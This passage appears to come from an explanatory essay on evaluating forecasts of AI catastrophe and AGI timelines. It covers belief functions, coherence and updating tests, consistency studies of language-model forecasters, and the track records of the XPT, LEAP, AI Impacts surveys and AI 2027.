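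The questions seem useful, but Lohn's formula for turning the answers into a probability is only one of several options. It discards the unseen faces. One could instead assume that each unseen face is as likely to have a star as not, which makes the probability of a star 2.5/6, or 42%. Under this rule, [0.25, 0.75, 0] still gives 25%, but [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 49.9% instead of 25%. When this much is unknown, the answer depends largely on the choice of formula.

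Combining experts raises a similar problem. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If everything else is ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and its Plausibility is 1. If everything else is evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict is the total weight on combinations where one expert says yes and the other says no:

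0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the other weights, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

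| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule can give strange results when experts conflict sharply. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that he has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule assigns the tumour a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts tend to read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives something close to an average. He acknowledges that no method is always best and that some produce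 paradoxical results.

He also acknowledges that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and would have less practice with this method than with probabilities. Their forecasts may be even harder to grade. A forecast of 25% loses some credibility with each decade that passes without a catastrophe, but neither survival nor extinction could do much to contradict a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997.

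A government with these figures would still need a rule for acting on them. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on a measure certain to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. The government would refuse if it acted on a Belief of 0.001, but pay if it acted on a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn expects that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive AI policy, but a government that always acted on Plausibility would have to spend money on almost any danger that nobody had studied.

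## Tests of consistency and of updating that need no outcome

Most forecasters state ordinary probabilities, which have to obey the rules of probability. If a person's forecasts break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, and a critic can say so without waiting for an outcome. The sceptic in the Metaculus employee's example made this kind of mistake when she gave a one-in-a-million risk that did not fit her own answers about a cyberattack. The rules also limit how much a forecaster can expect to change her mind, so critics can check her revisions too.

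### Why probabilities should fit together

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election that no other party can win. If she is willing to bet at her own odds, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and return $1, so she loses 20 cents whoever wins, a guaranteed loss that philosophers call a Dutch book.

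Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. For example, if two outcomes can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept given their probabilities, but that together guarantee they lose money. A bookmaker can construct one against a person if and only if that person's probabilities are incoherent.

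A forecaster can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, so some philosophers prefer an argument about accuracy. Whoever wins the election, one of her 60% forecasts will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, and the squared errors will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she had said 50% for each party, they would add up to 0.50, giving her a better Brier score either way.

This works for any incoherent forecasts. The two probabilities give a point on a graph, and the possible results are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total squared error is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the result that occurs. Coherent forecasts lie on the line between the corners. Moving the point (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest place on that line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both corners. With more forecasts, the line becomes a solid shape with a corner for every possible result, and moving to the nearest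 point of the shape still brings the forecasts closer to every corner.

Incoherence shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. So the argument does not show that 50% is the right forecast for each party. She may have been right about the Democrats and wrong about the Republicans, in which case she should have said 60% and 40%.

### Checking forecasts of AGI and doom

If AGI exists by 2030, it also exists by 2040, so nobody should give the earlier date a higher probability. The LEAP experts passed this check in June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. That assumption matters when comparing forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters thought AGI had an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, their median year was 2047. Their answers therefore imply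 a chance of AGI by 2047 of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%.

P(doom) also has to fit with the forecaster's other beliefs:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom given no AGI)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(doom) must be at least P(AGI) times P(doom given AGI). The XPT provides the numbers to check this. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by then. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median answers, along with the same participants' extinction forecasts from the tournament.

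| Group | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Product | AI extinction by 2100, as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.225% |
| AI experts | 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 2% |

Both groups pass. The difference between the last two columns is the part of the AI risk that comes from cases where AGI has not arrived by 2070. For the superforecasters this is 0.095 percentage points. They gave an 87% chance of no AGI by then, so they implicitly gave about a 0.11% chance of extinction in that case. The experts implicitly gave 1%.

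Differences in definition can easily spoil this kind of check. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, while the tournament question covered extinction caused by AI and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so a narrow failure would have meant little. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, which implies a 50% chance by then. Multiplying that by the 1% risk of extinction gives 0.5%, more than twice their forecast of 0.225%. But "advanced AI" only had to pass a few tests, whereas the 1% assumed AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely. The superforecasters also gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, which seems to contradict their 13% for AGI by 2070. These questions also used different definitions, and different numbers of people answered them.

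Even with identical definitions, the medians of a group can fail when every member passes. Imagine three forecasters who think that only AGI could cause doom:

| Forecaster | P(AGI) | P(doom given AGI) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Ben | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Clara | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 1% |

Each person's P(doom) is exactly their probability of AGI multiplied by their probability that AGI would be deadly. The medians of those two probabilities imply a P(doom) of at least 10%, but the median P(doom) is 1% because the people who expect AGI are not the people who expect it to be deadly.

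A group's medians can also pass when every member fails. Suppose three people give AGI probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%, doom given AGI probabilities of 20%, 90% and 10%, and P(doom) of 10%, 10% and 0.5%. Each P(doom) is too low, because the first two answers imply at least 18%, 18% and 1%. But the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which pass because the first two imply only 4%. The XPT result is therefore only weak evidence that individual superforecasters were coherent. Medians are more reliable for checking deadlines. If everyone in a group gives an event at least as high a probability by 2040 as by 2030, the group's medians will too.

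### Scoring AI models by consistency

Researchers have mostly used these checks on AI models, which can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) put 1,220 variants of 380 questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some pairs asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not. Others reworded the same question, or asked for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by 2025, 2028 and so on. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the chance that A and B happen together.

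The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, such a violation means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

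Both models are now several generations old, but improving one kind of consistency may still fail to improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failures on opposite questions fell to 2.9%, while its failures on reworded questions rose to 17.3%.

This work could not show whether consistent models are more accurate, because the questions had not resolved. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore used questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on ten rules, and measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If a model gives probabilities p and q to the same event in two wordings, the profit is

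−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% for the same event get an inconsistency score of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. This threshold is lenient for small probabilities. A forecaster who gave the same catastrophe a 0.1% chance and then a 1% chance would score 0.005 and pass, even though the second forecast is ten times the first.

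Models with more consistent forecasts generally had better (lower) Brier scores. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. It was higher, at 0.69 to 0.92, for a check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), which is essentially the rule that connects P(doom) with P(AGI). Some other checks did not indicate accuracy. On questions from news articles, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100% had slightly worse Brier scores.

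Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues found that the models' error rates on a standard academic exam had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.55 with their Brier scores. Consistency therefore seems to provide information that general ability does not, although the researchers warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters. They also left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% to every question.

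Making a forecaster consistent does not seem to make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to better satisfy particular consistency rules. The model improved on those rules, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without knowing anything about the events. For example, she could treat every event as an independent coin flip, giving each a 50% chance of happening and each pair a 25% chance of both happening.

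The strongest correlations are a reason to take consistency seriously as a sign of skill, at least when nobody is trying to optimise it. But they come from AI models forecasting events a few months ahead, and applying them to people forecasting extinction by 2100 is a large extrapolation. Paleka and colleagues have published another 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should show whether the relationship holds over a few years.

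### How much a forecaster should change her mind

A rational forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives an event a 10% probability but expects the next report on AI to move her to 15% on average, she already has a reason to say 15%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

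A rational forecaster expects her next change to average zero, but one direction can be much more likely than the other. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe this decade will probably lower her estimate slightly after each quiet year. The small chance that her estimate will jump to 100% balances the likely small falls. The statement that a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next change, often used as a summary, is therefore true only of the average change.

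*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the martingale property into a test that does not require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is her expected Brier score and falls to zero once she knows the answer. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so she should change her mind a lot only if she is, on average, learning a lot.

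Suppose someone forecasts the chance that two fair coin flips will both land heads, updating after each flip. She starts at 25%. If the first flip is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, so her movement (the sum of her squared changes) is 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

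The proof is short. If the forecaster moves from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Because the average of q is p, the right-hand side averages zero. The formula also shows that the test detects too much movement when a forecaster's probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, and too little when they tend to drift away from it.

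Consider someone whose P(doom) goes from 10% to 25%, then to 12%, then to 30%. Her movement is

0.15² + 0.13² + 0.18² = 0.072

Her uncertainty rose by 0.12, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Excess movement is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Because her uncertainty rose, her excess movement is her movement plus that rise, 0.072 + 0.12, or about 0.19.

This looks suspicious but doesn't prove that she updated badly, because the rule describes an average over everything that might have happened. She may have received two pieces of alarming news with some reassuring news in between. Augenblick and Rabin show how extreme a single sequence would have to be to count as evidence of bad updating. Someone who starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement of 0.09. If her movement exceeded 1.8 more than 5% of the time, that alone would raise the average above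 0.09. With a more careful argument, they reduce this limit to 1.64. A forecaster would have to move between 10% and 30% more than 40 times to exceed it.

A single sequence of forecasts is not enough to tell whether a forecaster moves too little. She may have kept her P(doom) at 10% for years because she ignores evidence, or because nothing important happened. Augenblick and Rabin's main test therefore averages over many sequences, and they recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 42 sequences like the one above.

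### What the updating tests have found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved unusually far on one question tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved close to the amount the theory predicts, once the researchers had removed very rapid changes.

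The test can find errors that calibration misses. Someone who forgets everything except the latest news may be perfectly calibrated, because she interprets that news correctly, but she will swing back and forth without ever becoming more certain. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters may be especially prone to overreacting, since they follow a constant stream of minor announcements.

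*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to AI models. The researchers had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 reason about a question in writing, and used another model to judge the probability implied at each step. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in probability from the starting probability. A rational reasoner should score zero on average. A positive score means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already thought.

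The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests in which a single model reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so each extra ten percentage points in the starting forecast predicted about 0.4 points more upward movement at each step. This effect is small but can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Models with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. At a score of about 0.04, models typically did worse than someone answering 50% every time. The researchers could not show the same relationship when models predicted which academic papers a conference would accept.

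The models' error was roughly the opposite of the human forecasters', whose probabilities drifted back towards 50%. However, He and colleagues studied how models' forecasts changed during reasoning, not in response to new evidence, so we can infer little from their results about how a model would revise an AGI forecast after reading the news.

### Why AGI dates move

The updating test might be applied to published AGI dates. Metaculus has a long-running question about when "weakly general AI", a milestone defined by a handful of tests, will arrive. In August 2025, the forecasters' median was April 2027. By July 2026, it was August 2028. The median moved 16 months later in 11 months, which could be read as a correction of excessive optimism.

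But the median was bound to move later if the AI did not arrive. Suppose the forecasters believed that the chance of arrival was the same every month. A median wait of 20 months in August 2025 then implies a 32% chance of arrival in the next 11 months. If the AI does not arrive in that time, the median wait is still 20 months, so the median date moves 11 months later, to March 2028, even if nobody has learned anything else. Only the other five months of the shift need another explanation.

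These forecasters would not be breaking the martingale rule. In August 2025, they gave a 50% chance of arrival by April 2027. After 11 months without arrival, that chance would fall to 27%. But there was also a 32% chance that the AI would have arrived, taking the probability to 100%, and the average is

0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 27% ≈ 50%

How much of the shift needs explaining depends on the shape of the forecast. The table compares three forecasts with the same median wait of 20 months.

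| Forecast in August 2025 | Shift in the median after 11 months without arrival |
|---|---|
| Every month equally likely for 40 months, then impossible | 5.5 months |
| The same chance each month for as long as it has not arrived | 11 months |
| A long tail, with a chance of t/(t + 20) that it arrives within t months | 22 months |

The long-tailed forecast would come from people who suspect that AI might be stuck for a long time. Each month that the AI doesn't arrive supports that suspicion, so the median can slip by more than the time that has passed. With such a forecast, the AI not arriving could explain all 16 months of the slip, and other news would have had to pull the date earlier. Two medians are not enough to tell these cases apart.

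A longer comparison also suggests that the news has not been disappointing overall. Hadshar reports a median of 2028 for the same question in October 2022. Almost four years later, the median was still 2028. If the chance of arrival were the same every month, the lack of arrival alone would have moved the median to around 2032, so other evidence must have brought it forward by about four years.

Another possibility is that different people answered in 2025 and 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus's AGI forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI.

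Following individuals avoids this problem. A compilation from April 2026 tracks people who had given at least two AGI forecasts with dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The researchers at the AI Futures Project also moved their dates later in 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026.

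These people were all reading the same news, so a dozen revisions in the same direction may amount to a single observation and need not mean that they were following fashion. Another year without AGI would also have pushed dates later in 2025, as it did on Metaculus. It cannot explain the moves to earlier dates in early 2026, which must reflect either new evidence or a change in how people interpreted the evidence. Some of the movement may not be real, because the compilation combines different definitions of AGI and some people changed theirs between forecasts.

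The compilation's author took the history of other people's revisions as a reason to expect to revise his own forecast, and therefore to revise it immediately. The martingale rule requires this, because a forecaster who expects her forecast to move earlier on average makes her current forecast worse by waiting for the news.

A proper test of whether forecasters change their views too much would need their probabilities of AGI by a fixed date, which avoid the problems with average and median dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain she was. Someone whose average date for AGI jumps between 2030 and 2060 may simply think that a small piece of evidence could resolve a great deal of uncertainty. Median dates are no better, since even a rational forecaster's median can be expected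 to drift. Researchers could eventually run the test if the same people gave their chance of AGI by the end of 2030 every few months, using one definition.

### Coherent forecasts can still be wrong

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a person who reasons correctly from a mistaken view of the world will pass their test. For example, someone certain that AI could never match humans could give AGI a probability of 0% for every date and never change her mind. She would be coherent, and her movement and uncertainty would both be zero, as the theory requires.

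In the XPT, a less extreme example, the superforecasters and the AI experts both passed the check on P(doom) despite their large disagreement, so the check cannot show which group to believe. It also gave no warning about AI progress. The organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that AI had advanced faster on benchmarks than participants expected.

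## Track records on questions that have already resolved

The superforecasters' and AI experts' results on short-term questions in the XPT might show which group was right about extinction, which the coherence of their forecasts could not. The tournament's organisers asked the same people about events that could happen within a few years and others that could happen by 2100, so that they could later check whether the more accurate forecasters were also the more worried ones.

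### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, although some accounts swap these two figures. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the format to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote over five million words explaining them.

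Every participant had to forecast the main catastrophes for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, they also gave cash to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by teammates. They paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast, too.

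The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. In rows that name one cause, the experts are specialists in that field, if there were any.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
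| Any catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| The same, caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

Karger had suspected that experts might exaggerate every small probability. But the experts agreed with the superforecasters about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, which counts against this. The two groups disagreed about risks that, unlike these, have no geological record to start from.

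The choice between the two groups can decide a practical question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes biological catastrophes more likely. Clancy treats the XPT forecasts as the best available estimates of the danger, and his results depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses.

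The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill should have converged on good predictions but didn't. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* partly blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Other readers doubted that the experts were typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

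### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Four were about AI performance on three standard tests of language models (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

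| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios in the last column gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. This would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the factor is closer to 3.

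The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. Their better AI forecasts may reflect real knowledge. They may also reflect the optimism of people who chose to work on a technology, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

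Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

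However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

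These results give some support to basing AGI timelines on trends, at least for a few years ahead. But the success of the "no change" rule should not reassure anyone about extinction, because a forecast of zero probability scores best until extinction happens.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently forecast higher or lower risks than the least accurate quarter. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views of long-run risk are most credible.

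In 2024, before the questions resolved, Karger predicted a "muddy picture." He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

A correlation near zero could mean that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated, or that the tournament was too small to detect a relationship. Suppose that all 169 participants had an accuracy score. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, its true size would have to be about

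(1.96 + 0.84) / √(169 − 3) ≈ 0.22

This is the correlation between beliefs and people's scores, which partly reflect luck. If lasting skill explained 30% of the variation in scores, the correlation between beliefs and skill would be 1/√0.3 times as large, or about 0.40. The 30% is only an illustration, but luck must have played a large part, because it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, and nobody had more than 38. A moderate relationship between skill and beliefs about extinction could therefore have gone undetected in the tournament, although a very strong one would probably have shown up.

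The choice of questions was also a problem. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed much. If two groups make the same forecast, the outcome cannot show which group is better at forecasting. More participants would not have helped, because the questions did not cover what the groups disagreed about.

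The people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when results were unlikely to embarrass them. The data also fit an explanation that does not involve bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the price of hydrogen, or even about test scores in 2024.

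The accuracy scores also combined very different subjects. Skill at forecasting carbon capture may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI, so an overall score could hide a relationship between AI forecasting and beliefs about AI risk. The organisers could score the AI questions alone, but there were so few that luck would affect those scores even more.

Even so, the finding weakens the popular argument that people should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate because of their better record, since their record was not better in this tournament. It also weakens the popular argument that people should prefer the experts' 3% because they were less surprised by AI progress. People with excellent records also disagree about the risk. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford had stood out in a forecasting contest, and that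 all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He acknowledged that he had picked only a few names and already shared their concern.

### What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

A longer record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In 2016 its founder, Katja Grace, asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found them impressively accurate. By his count, the researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. He graded their 2023 date for good history essays as exactly right. The only milestone outside their 90% confidence interval was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done.

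Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that happened earlier than the researchers expected and none that happened later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% interval. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted that this would happen in 2027. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the judges said reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the researchers expected AI to master tasks was also only weakly correlated with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

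Alexander suspects that many researchers lacked detailed views and chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem. Their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if they had given the same waiting times in both surveys, and would have stayed the same if they had held firm views and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. If Alexander's explanation is right, the first survey looked good because the usual guess for a medium-hard problem happened to be about right in 2016.

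*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research that found a similar habit in forecasts of AGI, which tended to place it 15 to 25 years in the future. The median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. The wait fell from 45 years to 24, so the researchers were not just repeating the same number. But 24 years is within the 15-to-25-year range, and the review leaves open whether they were responding to evidence.

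Alexander's grades also depended on when he gave them. The 2016 researchers predicted that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. In 2023, nobody could yet know whether that was too late, because AI had not done it. AI's gold-medal result in 2025 was at the Olympiad, a different contest for younger students, but it makes 2051 look decades too late. The 2022 researchers, who did badly on other milestones, had moved the date to 2027. Nine more milestones that AI had not reached by 2023 had a median date of 2026 in the first survey. They include assembling any Lego set and composing a song that listeners cannot distinguish from one by Taylor Swift. The 2016 researchers' final grade could therefore still change considerably.

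Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the results don't show that the same people became worse at forecasting. The surveys test the practice of asking AI researchers, and good results in one survey did not guarantee good results in another.

Alexander also used an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Metaculus's record on AI is therefore good but weaker than on other topics, either because AI is harder to forecast or because the site chose harder questions about it.

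### Recent forecasts of AI progress

An early result from the LEAP panel suggests that forecasters still underestimate AI progress, as the XPT participants did before ChatGPT existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

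The forecast was wrong under the question's rules, but the large miss is fairly weak evidence about how badly the experts misjudged AI. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The leading models had solved one each when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was also about the best score by any model. If ten models of that standard took the test with independent luck, there would be a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more.

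Another LEAP forecast concerns METR's time horizon, which measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, when the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

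The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts may still prove roughly right, but because the record can only rise, they are now much more likely to be too low than too high. The superforecasters also no longer seem more sceptical than the experts. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks with the same reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. The fact that superforecasters underestimated AI in 2022 may therefore no longer be a good reason to give their forecasts less weight than the experts'.

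The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped write it, compared its early predictions with what had happened. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the group later put the figure at "more like 75%". If the pace stayed constant, developments the scenario placed two years ahead would take a little over three years at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%.

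Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing a grade that shows they were too optimistic about the speed of progress. But they graded their own work, which meant deciding which predictions to include, how to interpret the vague ones and how to combine different measures into a single pace. Any of these choices could move the result by ten points. An independent grader using rules written in 2025 would have been more convincing. The grade also covers the least controversial part of the scenario. Most of the dramatic events come later, when AI systems speed up their own development, and a steady pace of 65% or 75% doesn't show whether that will happen.

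*AI 2027* still came closer to the actual speed of progress than many sceptics would have expected. Together with the XPT and LEAP results, its record suggests that AI has recently advanced more slowly than the forecasters with the fastest timelines predicted, but faster than most panels of experts and superforecasters predicted. These results help in judging timelines over the next few years, but are much less useful for judging forecasts of what happens after AGI.

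### From near questions to far ones
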